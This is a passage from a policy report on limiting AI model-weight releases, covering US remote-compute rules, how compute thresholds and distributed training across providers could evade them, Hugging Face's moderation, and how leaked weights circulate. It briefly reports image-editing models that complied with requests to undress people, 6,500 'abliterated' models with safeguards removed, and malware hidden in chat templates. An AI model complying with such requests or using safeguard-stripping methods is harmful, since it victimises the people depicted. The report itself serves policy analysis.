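Companies are exempt from the limits when they rent out compute for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or content for users, if the exporter files a report. The exemption covers only systems designed and used exclusively for recommendations, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software is excluded. Applying the exemption therefore requires someone to know what the chips are doing. Large recommenders also take a lot of training, so power and traffic records may not be enough to distinguish them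 from language models.

A data centre that already provides a "significant" volume of compute to restricted companies can keep doing so for 90 days, until 17 February 2027, but must get a licence by then. AnJie Broad warns that applying by that date is not enough. The rule does not define "significant", though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to assume that anything above 12 million TPP qualifies. According to VOA (2026), the American public broadcaster, BIS confirmed the February deadline for some operators in guidance of 1 December and said it would review requests case by case. How BIS handles those requests will matter more than the wording of the rule, because a generous policy would leave most existing arrangements in place.

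Section 744.24 covers exports and transfers abroad, but chips in an American data centre have not left the country. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not by its terms reach compute rented from a facility in the United States. A Chinese laboratory might therefore face fewer legal obstacles renting chips in Texas than in Norway. However, an American provider could refuse the business for other reasons, and the US government could observe or stop a training run much more easily in Texas.

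The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the statutory power to impose every part of the rule. BIS also asserts that since 2023 it has been illegal to export chips to a data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the compute, and it has invited companies that did this to report themselves. A provider that relied on the earlier advice may well contest this, but many providers will probably stop serving Chinese laboratories before a court decides.

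### How much training fits under the threshold

The limit is on computing capacity at any one time, whereas governments usually measure training runs by total operations. To compare them, take 750 H100s, just below the limit, each performing about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days:

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about one forty-third of 10^26. At the same rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years.

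But 2.3 × 10^24 operations is not trivial. DeepSeek reported training V3, the base model for R1, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a Chinese-market version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A cluster of 750 H800s would take about five months to do this. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the model uses 32 billion weights for each token. By the usual approximation of six operations per active weight per token, that comes to 3 × 10^24 operations, or just under four months at the threshold.

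Kimi K3, which came out a year after K2, presumably took more compute. If Moonshot used ten times as much as for K2, about 3 × 10^25 operations, training it on the same cluster would take more than three years. That multiple is an assumption, but it illustrates the rule's likely effect. If the rule works as intended, Chinese laboratories could still train models like those of early 2025 on rented chips, but they could not rent enough chips in one place to train much larger ones.

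Better algorithms gradually weaken any such limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a 43-fold gap closes in log 43 ÷ log *g* years. Training for a full year instead of 90 days narrows the gap to about 11-fold, and the table also gives the result for that case.

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until a 90-day run is enough | Years until a one-year run is enough |
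|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 6x | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 16x | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 60x | 0.9 | 0.6 |

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest rate. It covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval alone means closing the 90-day gap could take between 2.3 and 6.3 years.

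The 6x figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, which puts scores from many benchmarks on a single capability scale. The figure depends on how well that scale compares models of different generations, and on estimates of training compute, which developers often do not disclose.

The highest rates of algorithmic progress are from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability fell. The median across capability levels was 16x a year, and an average that he weighted by his own judgment was 60x. He presented it as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

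Scher's question is the most relevant here, because developers who catch up with a known capability threaten a release limit. But part of what he measured probably comes from distillation. A small model that learns from a stronger model's answers looks very efficient only because someone else paid to train the stronger one. If the leading American companies can prevent distillation, catching up should take longer. Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It finds that much of the historical efficiency gain depended on scale. If so, a laboratory with 750 chips benefits less than one with 100,000.

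BIS could respond by lowering the threshold. To keep pace with a 3x yearly gain, it would have to lower it to about 250 H100s after one year and 84 after two. A university department or a small start-up could obtain a cluster of 84 H100s. Egan and Heim wanted an adjustable threshold that would keep covering frontier developers without burdening others, but these two goals conflict once training a dangerous model no longer requires a frontier amount of compute.

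### Training across many sites

A laboratory could also try to stay under the limit by dividing one run among several providers. In ordinary training the chips exchange updates after every step, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in one place. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets each site train alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates with the others. In DeepMind's experiments this reduced communication about 500-fold.

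Each of the largest training runs across several sites belongs to a single company. Google trained Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, in more than one of its own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^25 operations. Spreading a run like this across sites does not hide it, because one company operates them all. If a company rented out such a network, the provision on linked data centres would apply.

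Training runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller but growing quickly. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. This took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took nearly 5 × 10^23 operations. That is eight times as many as INTELLECT-1, but only a fifth of what a cluster at the BIS threshold can do in 90 days.

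Provider checks are poorly suited to training runs spread across many participants. A participant with one server of eight B200s contributes 288,000 TPP, about 2 per cent of the limit. A provider renting out that server would see a small, ordinary customer, and a participant who owns the server has no provider. But a project that recruits strangers over the internet is hard to keep secret, so a government could learn of it from its website.

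A more serious threat is a single laboratory that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. Together, the 7,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, though slow connections between the sites would reduce that total. If the limit applies to each site, the laboratory would not have to hide its identity, because every provider could check it, find a Chinese parent and correctly conclude that the rental was below 12 million TPP. BIS might argue that the laboratory's software had turned the ten sites into linked data centres, but it would then have to show that a provider knew, or was aware of a high probability, that the other nine were involved.

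To find a training run spread across several providers, someone has to compare their records. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, providers would report high-risk customers to the government, which could notice the same customer in several reports. Section 744.24 mostly leaves the records with data centres and their suppliers, who must be able to produce them for BIS. That may be enough for an investigation after the fact, but it will not reliably reveal a distributed run in time to stop it.

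### Early reports from Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters published the first detailed account of its consequences, which The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The account relies on unnamed people familiar with the two companies, neither of which immediately responded to requests for comment.

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One source said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule is unlikely to explain why the model was already late, since BIS published it only in mid-November. The same source blamed part of the delay on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai's work had not stopped, since it released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights, on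 23 November.

Moonshot looks more exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. According to a person with knowledge of its operations, it expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access, which could put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. That is the worst case, and with a licence some of Moonshot's existing providers could keep serving it after February.

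The Business Times also cites a report in The Information that Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that sum would pay for about 1.6 × 10^26 operations on B200 chips, about 70 times as many as in the 90-day run at the threshold. If the report is accurate, the cancelled deal is better evidence of an effect than the late models, because it concerns computing power directly. But chip shipments to Indonesia came under a separate licence requirement on the same day, and either measure could have ended the deal.

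The two pressures on these companies should affect different stages of their work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation have a nearer-term effect on post-training, which refines a finished base model, while limits on remote compute would hurt the large pretraining runs behind flagship releases. If he is right, the rule would mainly affect the models due in 2027. Until then, it will be hard to tell whether the compute limits or the distillation safeguards caused a late release.

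Both companies also have alternatives. Reuters reports that Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Renting large clusters of American chips in Europe would not avoid the legal restrictions, since section 744.24 applies there too. But it is unclear whether European data centres will check their customers as carefully as those in Malaysia, where everyone now expects scrutiny. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that the impact will vary by developer, because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei.

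### Making publication a condition of rental

Like the rules on chip shipments, section 744.24 applies based on who the customer is and whom it works for, regardless of what it plans to do with the weights. The wording on indirect access also covers a customer "providing" models to a Chinese company, and someone might stretch that to include publishing weights that Chinese companies download. That reading seems unlikely, because the rule concerns services to particular companies. The same rule deletes the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exports of model weights.

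A government could add to the checks by making customers above a threshold declare whether they intend to release the weights, and forbidding providers to serve those who say yes. But a customer determined to release the weights would lie, so the rule would have the same weakness as a condition on chip sales.

When training ends, the weights are on the provider's disks, so under a stronger version the provider could refuse to let a customer remove a very large file until a regulator had approved the transfer. This would give the provider some control over release as well as training. It would also delay every customer that moves a private model to its own servers, and the provider would have to recognise a weight file that the customer may have encrypted or split into pieces. Once a customer had approval to move the weights for private use, the provider, like a chip supplier, could not prevent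 their publication.

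## What can a model hub refuse or remove?

Developers usually publish weights through a model hub, so a hub, unlike a chip supplier or compute provider, can act at the moment of release. Hugging Face, the largest hub, gives each model a repository, which is a folder on its servers that holds the weights, a description and the settings needed to run the model. According to its documentation, a repository keeps the history of its files so that users can return to an earlier version. A file deleted from the latest version can therefore remain available in an older one.

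Users can search the hub, download models, or try them in Spaces, which are small web applications that run on Hugging Face's servers. Uploaders can gate a model, which requires users to share contact details and accept conditions before they can download the files. Gating works only as long as nobody with access passes the files on.

A developer can release model weights without a hub. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) quotes Hugging Face researchers who recall that developers once posted trained models "anywhere", which made them hard to find and often incompatible with other people's software. Hugging Face fixed those problems, so a developer it turns away loses convenience and an audience but can still publish. The French company Mistral released its first model in September 2023 by posting a torrent link, which lets users download a file from one another.

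### One large hub and many smaller ones

Hugging Face hosted about 300,000 models in August 2023, according to Gorwa and Veale. *Unmoderated by Design*, a study by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) for the non-profit AI Forensics, puts the number at 2.9 million by July 2026. Nvidia said in September that the site had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, Fortune (2026) reports. Many of these models are near-copies that hardly anyone downloads, so the count is a poor measure of Hugging Face's share of model use.

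China has blocked Hugging Face, and the main hub there is Alibaba's ModelScope. Alibaba said in mid-2025 that ModelScope had about 70,000 models and 16 million users. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has far more users than either hub, but it is designed for code and rejects ordinary files above 100 megabytes, so projects on GitHub often link to weights stored elsewhere.

In November 2023, Gorwa and Veale listed 11 services that let outsiders upload models. Most were American companies, so an American rule could have bound them. But one, Shoggoth, was a peer-to-peer system with no known home country and no content policy.

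*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds that a small number of models, including Wan 2.x, produce a disproportionate share of the pornographic AI video online. Variants of Wan spread mainly through a few platforms, such as Civitai, a hub for image and video models. Removing those variants would probably reduce casual misuse, but it would not stop someone determined to release them.

### Hugging Face's rules

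Hugging Face's content policy dated 10 April 2025, which was still current in October 2026, bans any sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, and anything unlawful or intentionally deceptive. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, holds a copy. Its *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a clause that also bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code.

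Hugging Face requires uploaders to take appropriate steps beforehand to minimise the risk that their content could help someone generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this as a duty for Australian users. Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other machine-learning content as the technology develops. ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets out no criteria or process for these decisions.

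None of the clauses that ConductAtlas reproduces mentions a level of dangerous capability or an amount of training compute. The closest is the ban on hacking tools, but it depends on what someone designed the content to do. It could therefore allow a general-purpose model that is extremely good at breaking into networks, even though it would prohibit a weak model that its uploader advertises for hacking. Hugging Face could use its discretion to refuse the stronger model without changing any rule, but its staff would have no standard to apply and developers could not predict the decision.

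When a user breaks its rules, Hugging Face can remove or disable the content and suspend or close the account. An uploader can answer a copyright complaint with a counter-notice, and the complainant then has 14 US business days to take legal action. Users who disagree with other decisions can complain to the company by email or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

This system was built to respond to complaints. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) says that users and uploaders should settle conflicts together and that staff intervene "only when necessary". In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, asked the owner of a Space to add guardrails after several reports. Such a request is reasonable for a careless uploader, but it would come too late to enforce a release limit, since the weights would already be available.

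### What hubs have removed, and what prompted them

The best-known early removal was of GPT-4chan. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board notorious for extremism. His chatbot posted over 30,000 messages on the board, and he uploaded the model to Hugging Face. Three days later, after other researchers had objected, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, proposed keeping the model online with more warnings and without the features that made it easy to run. Staff eventually blocked it completely. Hugging Face had no content policy for such cases at the time, and Kilcher's publicity had made the model easy to notice.

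Staff have also removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing. Gorwa and Veale found two examples, one of which had Winnie the Pooh in its name instead of Xi's, so a filter looking for "Xi Jinping" would have missed it. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder removed one model himself, citing the terms of the underlying software, which ruled out political purposes, and Hugging Face's ban on impersonation without consent. But similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. This suggests that case-by-case removal produced inconsistent results, though it does not prove that Hugging Face was favouring China, which had recently blocked its site.

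Gorwa and Veale also studied how GitHub handles hacking tools, which pose a similar problem to dangerous models because defenders need them too. In March 2021 GitHub removed a researcher's working exploit for Microsoft Exchange, an email server, while attackers were breaking into Exchange servers around the world. Critics accused GitHub of protecting a product of its owner, Microsoft. That June GitHub revised its rules to allow security research that could also help attackers, but kept the power to restrict material during an ongoing attack. Waiting for an attack may be sensible with an exploit, which loses most of its value once people repair the flaw. No comparable repair makes a dangerous model harmless, so a release limit applied only once an attack had begun would come too late.

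Civitai, the third platform in the study, has struggled with sexual images of real people and banned models of real people in 2025. Users re-uploaded many of the banned models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found about 5,000. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that one model, which sexualised a teenage likeness of an actress, had been online for almost five months. Many of the files had explicit names, and a public tool let anyone search for them. Hugging Face removed some after the journalists sent it links, but others remained, as did the accounts of the most prolific uploaders.

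In a more systematic test for AI Forensics in summer 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin gave each of the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a six-word instruction to undress her. Seven of the models complied. The researchers also used a language model to review the code of the most-liked Spaces across 14 types of task. Among the Spaces that produce images or video, the review found checks on outputs in only 3 per cent and no checks on users' inputs.

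The researchers then published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only error messages. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct submissions. A language model classified 73 per cent as sexual, and 83 per cent of those aimed to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. Some users may have been counted more than once because they reworded a failed request. Even so, the results are strong evidence that Hugging Face was not preventing a use that its policy forbids.

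On 30 July, two days after AI Forensics published its findings, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Delangue to ask how Hugging Face reviewed tools before they became public, how many it had since removed, and how victims could report them (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She requested answers by 20 August. Her figures came from AI Forensics and WIRED, so the letter shows political pressure but does not independently confirm the findings. In France, the high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

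Hugging Face had reportedly said that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across its whole platform. On 5 August, researchers at AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically found Spaces able to undress people in photos (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). Hugging Face could still be right, since testing an application once is much easier than monitoring everything its users do. The prototype suggests that checks before publication could work for this kind of application. But testing for this ability takes only one picture and one sentence, while finding out whether a model can break into a well-defended network takes much more work.

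Hugging Face has been similarly selective about models that could help hackers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in November the company removed one model that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. In July it had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards. Staff could find these models with a simple search, so the company either accepts them or does not prioritize removing them. It may have good reasons, since security researchers and novelists can have lawful uses for a model that refuses fewer requests.

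Complaints can get content removed from a hub, sometimes quickly. On 16 October 2026 the security company Aikido told Hugging Face about 42 phishing pages in its Spaces, and all of them were offline by 29 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands*. But 23 of them were more than a year old. Late removal protects far more people from a phishing page, which stops working when the host takes it down, than from model weights, which still work for anyone who has downloaded them.

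### Hugging Face, Nvidia and the incentive to refuse

Hugging Face has publicly committed itself to open models, with some qualifications. Its policy team says it champions "responsible openness". The company has argued against treating release as all or nothing, and for more ways to control how people share and reuse models. In July 2026 it was among 25 companies that signed a letter urging the US government not to impose undue limits on open weights, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI*. Hugging Face could still obey a rule it opposes, but it is unlikely to adopt a broad one voluntarily.

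Hugging Face's prospective owner, Nvidia, has a larger financial stake. In September it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times the company's annualised revenue of $150 million. The sale had not closed by early December, according to Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA*, and the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions do not necessarily lead to a lawsuit.

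Open models matter to Nvidia partly because OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are developing their own chips, as Fortune (2026) points out. If those customers buy less, Nvidia will depend more on the many smaller companies that run open models. Nvidia warned that government restrictions on open-source AI and Chinese models could harm its business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. A release limit would therefore require Hugging Face, as Nvidia's subsidiary, to reduce the supply of open models, which help sell Nvidia's chips.

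The purchase might nonetheless make Hugging Face more responsive to legal orders, because Nvidia has much more to lose from a penalty than an independent Hugging Face would. When exporting its chips to Southeast Asia became legally risky, Nvidia reportedly halted shipments to whole countries, which went further than the rule required. Nvidia could similarly lobby against a limit on model releases before it is adopted, then apply it very broadly.

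Nvidia's ownership would also create a conflict of interest over which models to block. Nvidia calls itself the largest contributor on Hugging Face, with more than 500 models, and a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) expects the hub to favour Nvidia over its competitors. If Hugging Face refused a model from one of Nvidia's rivals on safety grounds, outsiders would need a way to check the reasons, as they did when GitHub removed the exploit for its owner's product.

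Tech.eu (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised the hub would keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder". Huang resigned in November, before the sale closed, and his promise may not bind his successor. Delangue said Hugging Face would keep fighting for open AI regardless.

New law is also changing the incentives around sexual deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the systems have adequate safeguards, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as aimed at the companies that develop such systems and the people who use them, so a hub's duties are less clear.

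### Checking a model at upload

To enforce a release limit, a hub would have to check models before strangers can download them. It could do this in five steps:

1. Keep each new upload private until it has passed an automatic check.
2. Require the uploader to state who trained the model, which existing model it builds on and how much compute the training took. Above the threshold, the uploader would also have to show a regulator's approval.
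3. Compare the files and the account with lists of restricted models and known developers.
4. Test the capabilities of models that look powerful or whose origin is unclear.
5. Publish, refuse or refer the model to a regulator, with a way for the uploader to appeal.

The first step has a partial precedent, since Hugging Face already scans uploaded files for malware. But a hub would have to repeat its checks whenever someone changes a model's files or makes a private repository public. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* reports that a security researcher found malware in five uncensored models. In one case, the uploader published the model on 14 November 2026 with malicious code that nothing could yet run. The uploader activated the code 12 days later by changing the chat template, a block of text in the model file's header that programs read when they load the model.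 There is also little time to correct a mistake. In an example that Hugging Face published to promote a security product, an outsider downloaded a private dataset four minutes after someone made it public.

Testing every model would be too expensive. Hugging Face's collection grew by about 2.6 million models between August 2023 and July 2026, or roughly 2,400 a day. If a useful test of dangerous capabilities takes eight chips for a day at $3 per chip-hour, it costs $576, and testing every new model would cost about $500 million a year, more than three times Hugging Face's revenue. Testing one in a hundred would cost about $5 million, but the hub would need a cheap way to choose which ones to test.

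File size is a poor guide to training compute, which also depends on the number of tokens the developer used, and the file does not show that number. Covenant-72B, the model that volunteers trained over the internet, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B are almost the same size. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens and Covenant's developers about 1.1 trillion, so Llama took roughly 13 times as much compute. A hub could not work this out from the two files alone and would have to rely on the uploader's declaration or published estimates.

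A model's contents are also harder to inspect than a picture's. Gorwa and Veale point out that a model both contains information and works as a tool, and that neither the information nor the tool's function is visible from the file. GPT-J, for instance, has memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data, but someone has to prompt it to find out what it will reproduce.

### Known laboratories and unlabelled copies

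A hub could easily spot a well-known laboratory's new model. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, for example, takes up 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and Z.ai publishes under its own name and wants people to know about its models. Hugging Face also often works with laboratories before a major release so that its software supports the model from the first day. It could then require a regulator's approval before publishing the model. This might be enough to constrain a laboratory that wants customers and a good reputation, but a Chinese laboratory could publish on ModelScope instead.

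An unlabelled derivative is much harder to spot. Its uploader may use a new account, choose a meaningless name and not say which model it came from. Comparing files does not help if the uploader has fine-tuned or quantised the model. The count of 6,500 models without safeguards was possible only because uploaders had tagged them honestly.

Some derivatives are not complete models. Many of the deepfake models that Transformer found were LoRAs, or low-rank adaptations, which contain only the changes that fine-tuning makes to an existing model. A LoRA represents the change to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin grids. An 8,192 by 8,192 grid has about 67 million weights. A LoRA of rank 16 needs two grids of 8,192 by 16, which have about 262,000 weights in total, or 0.4 per cent as many. A hub that tested only large files would miss the LoRA, and testing the LoRA alone would reveal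 nothing, because it works only with the original model.

How much this matters depends on whether the original weights are already public. If they are not, people outside the laboratory can make a derivative only if someone steals the weights. A thief could upload them under a bland name, but most users would not find them through search. The thief would therefore have to advertise the link elsewhere, as Kilcher did for his own model on YouTube, and people who followed it could start downloading before the hub's staff heard about it.

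## How far do removed or leaked weights keep circulating?

Deleting a model from a hub does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can post it on another hub, as users did with models that Civitai had banned, or share it without a hub.

In a peer-to-peer network such as BitTorrent, each user's computer downloads pieces of a file from other users and passes them on. There is no central copy to delete, and the file stays available as long as the people online have all the pieces between them. Companies use the same technique for routine work. Dragonfly's *P2P accelerated AI model downloads* (2026) describes a tool that fetches models from Hugging Face and ModelScope for peer-to-peer distribution. An internet provider that blocked all peer-to-peer traffic would therefore also disrupt lawful users.

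File size is a practical obstacle. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 takes up 1.5 terabytes, or 12 trillion bits. Downloading it over a line that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 12,000 seconds, or about 3.3 hours. The table compares three sets of files at full line speed, which real downloads rarely reach.

| Files | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
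| GLM-5.4 at 16 bits per weight (1.5 TB) | 33 hours | 3.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| GLM-5.4 quantised to 4 bits (375 GB) | 8.3 hours | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| All four sizes of Meta's first LLaMA (219 GB) | 4.9 hours | 29 minutes | 3 minutes |

Someone with an ordinary home connection would need a day and a half to download the full model, and may not have the disk space. A company or university would need an afternoon at most. The delay also gives a hub a little time to act. If it removes the full file within three hours, nobody on a 1-gigabit line can have finished downloading it, but someone who rents a server with a 10-gigabit connection could have finished in 20 minutes.

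Copies can then multiply quickly. If everyone with a complete copy sends it to one new person every 3.3 hours, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, or 33 hours. Home connections usually upload more slowly than they download, so real growth would probably be slower.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta introduced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Meta offered the weights only to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who accepted a non-commercial licence. Meta decided on each application separately.

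A week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that several other torrents soon appeared and that one person proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for the model. In *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Cox called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak. It acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

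Users also put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta responded with takedown requests. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee osanseviero posted one of these requests on the page of a LLaMA Space and asked the Space's owner and Meta to discuss it in public. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, warned users not to upload the weights.

The largest takedown came on 20 March, when Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a script by the developer Shawn Presser that downloaded all four models. Other users had copied the project hundreds of times, and Meta alleged that all or most of the copies also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. The project contained instructions for fetching the weights from elsewhere, so the takedown did not remove 403 copies of LLaMA.

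In an interview transcript that he published as shawwn (2023), Presser said he had downloaded LLaMA from Facebook, not 4chan. According to SourcePulse's *llama-dl*, a listing online in February 2026, Facebook shut down the script's original download link, and the script then switched to a mirror, a copy of the files on another server. The listing still linked to the project on GitHub but does not explain how the project came back after the takedown. It gives the script's speed as about 40 megabytes per second, 3.6 times as fast as the torrent. Downloading all the weights at that speed would take about an hour and a half.

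The takedowns removed some of the most convenient ways to get LLaMA, at least for a while, but there is no sign that they stopped the torrents. In a June letter to Meta, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley described the model as available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight" (*Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter*, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had tried to prevent a leak and what takedown notices it had sent.

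The senators also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA and took down shortly after its release because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. But SourcePulse still lists a Stanford project for training such a model, so taking the chatbot offline did not prevent people who had LLaMA from making their own.

The LLaMA case is good evidence that weights can leak from a restricted release within days, and that ordinary copyright notices cannot remove them from circulation. It is weaker evidence about how much a government could achieve. Meta presumably had little reason to keep pursuing copies after it openly released the successor, Llama 2, in July 2023. A state that made possessing the weights a serious crime would probably deter many people who ignored Meta's licence, though it would still have to find the copies.

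### China's block of Hugging Face

China's block on Hugging Face is a better test of state power, since it cut off a whole country from the largest hub. The main evidence for when the block began comes from GFWeb, a system that tests websites from inside and outside China. Its developers studied 20 months of measurements, up to September 2023, according to the computing association USENIX. Chiu (2024), who had early access to the system, reports that its data show the block began on 7 May 2023.

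L-Squared reports in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC* that access to Hugging Face from China came back soon after the first complaints, but that the site had been unavailable again since at least 12 September. Hugging Face acknowledged the problem in October and said it could do little about government regulations. Matsakis (2023) suggested in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* that the cause might be generative AI rules that took effect in August. Those rules alone cannot explain a block in May, although officials may have been anticipating them.

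China's block on Hugging Face was thorough. In March and April 2024, Berger and Shavitt sent queries to 124,728 servers in China that convert website names into numerical addresses (*Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms*, 2024). For Hugging Face, 98 per cent of the answers were wrong and only 1 per cent were correct. The study found no comparable blocking in Hong Kong or Macau.

These measurements show how many servers gave false addresses, not how many people could still get models. L-Squared expected researchers at companies and universities to keep their access, because they can often legally use virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic around the block. The block affected individual programmers more, because some had no reliable VPN and others may have been frightened by a case in which a programmer had to forfeit three years' salary after using one.

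Mirrors made the block easier to get around. Hugging Face's own download software lets users switch to a mirror by changing one setting, the download address. One Chinese mirror, Sufy's *Huggingface 镜像站*, presents itself as a public-interest project for AI developers. MindNLP's *Use mirror to download models and datasets* describes a software library's built-in support for several mirrors. Mirrors do not always work well. pyVideoTrans, a video-translation program that used one by default, warned users about failed downloads and request limits.

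Chinese hubs were a poor substitute at first. L-Squared found about 200 results for "Llama" on the code-hosting site Gitee and more than 9,000 on Hugging Face. Alibaba's ModelScope had just over 1,000 models in July 2023, and companies seemed reluctant to contribute to a competitor's hub. A year later it had 5,749, according to *Models Are Codes* (2024), while Hugging Face had 752,269. By mid-2025 ModelScope had about 70,000. The block may have contributed to this growth, but it is hard to say how much because Chinese laboratories were also producing many more models.

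Since their government blocked Hugging Face, Chinese laboratories have become leading publishers of open models, and they still use the site. Many people had expected the block to do serious damage. One Chinese commenter whom L-Squared translated predicted that the country would "inevitably be behind" in AI, and Xu gave the block a prominent place in his argument in *China may stay permanently behind the US in generative AI*. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) counts about 174 million Hugging Face downloads for the Chinese model families it sampled and 19 million for the others. These counts are not an estimate of market share, because the sample covers only 18 models that process both images and text, and one user can download a model many times. They do show that a national block on a hub need not stop that country's developers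 from publishing there.

But Beijing was probably not trying to stop every download. Chiu found that censors had focused on tools for generating content, especially images and video. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told her that developers might get around the blocks with VPNs, while ordinary people would find it harder to make politically sensitive material. In a 2026 forum thread, *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, users reported losing access to Spaces, where people can try models in a browser. Nobody seems to have measured this second block, but it would fit Ding's explanation.

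Chinese mirrors operated openly, so the government presumably tolerated them. It could order domestic hubs and mirrors to delete a particular model's files, which would make the model much harder to get in China but would not affect copies in other countries.

### What happened when companies dropped Kiwi Farms

*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) studies an attempt to remove an entire website, the forum Kiwi Farms. Its members have organised harassment campaigns, and some of the people they targeted have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member falsely told Canadian police that a trans activist had committed murders, so that armed officers would go to her home. The activist then started a campaign to persuade technology companies to drop the forum.

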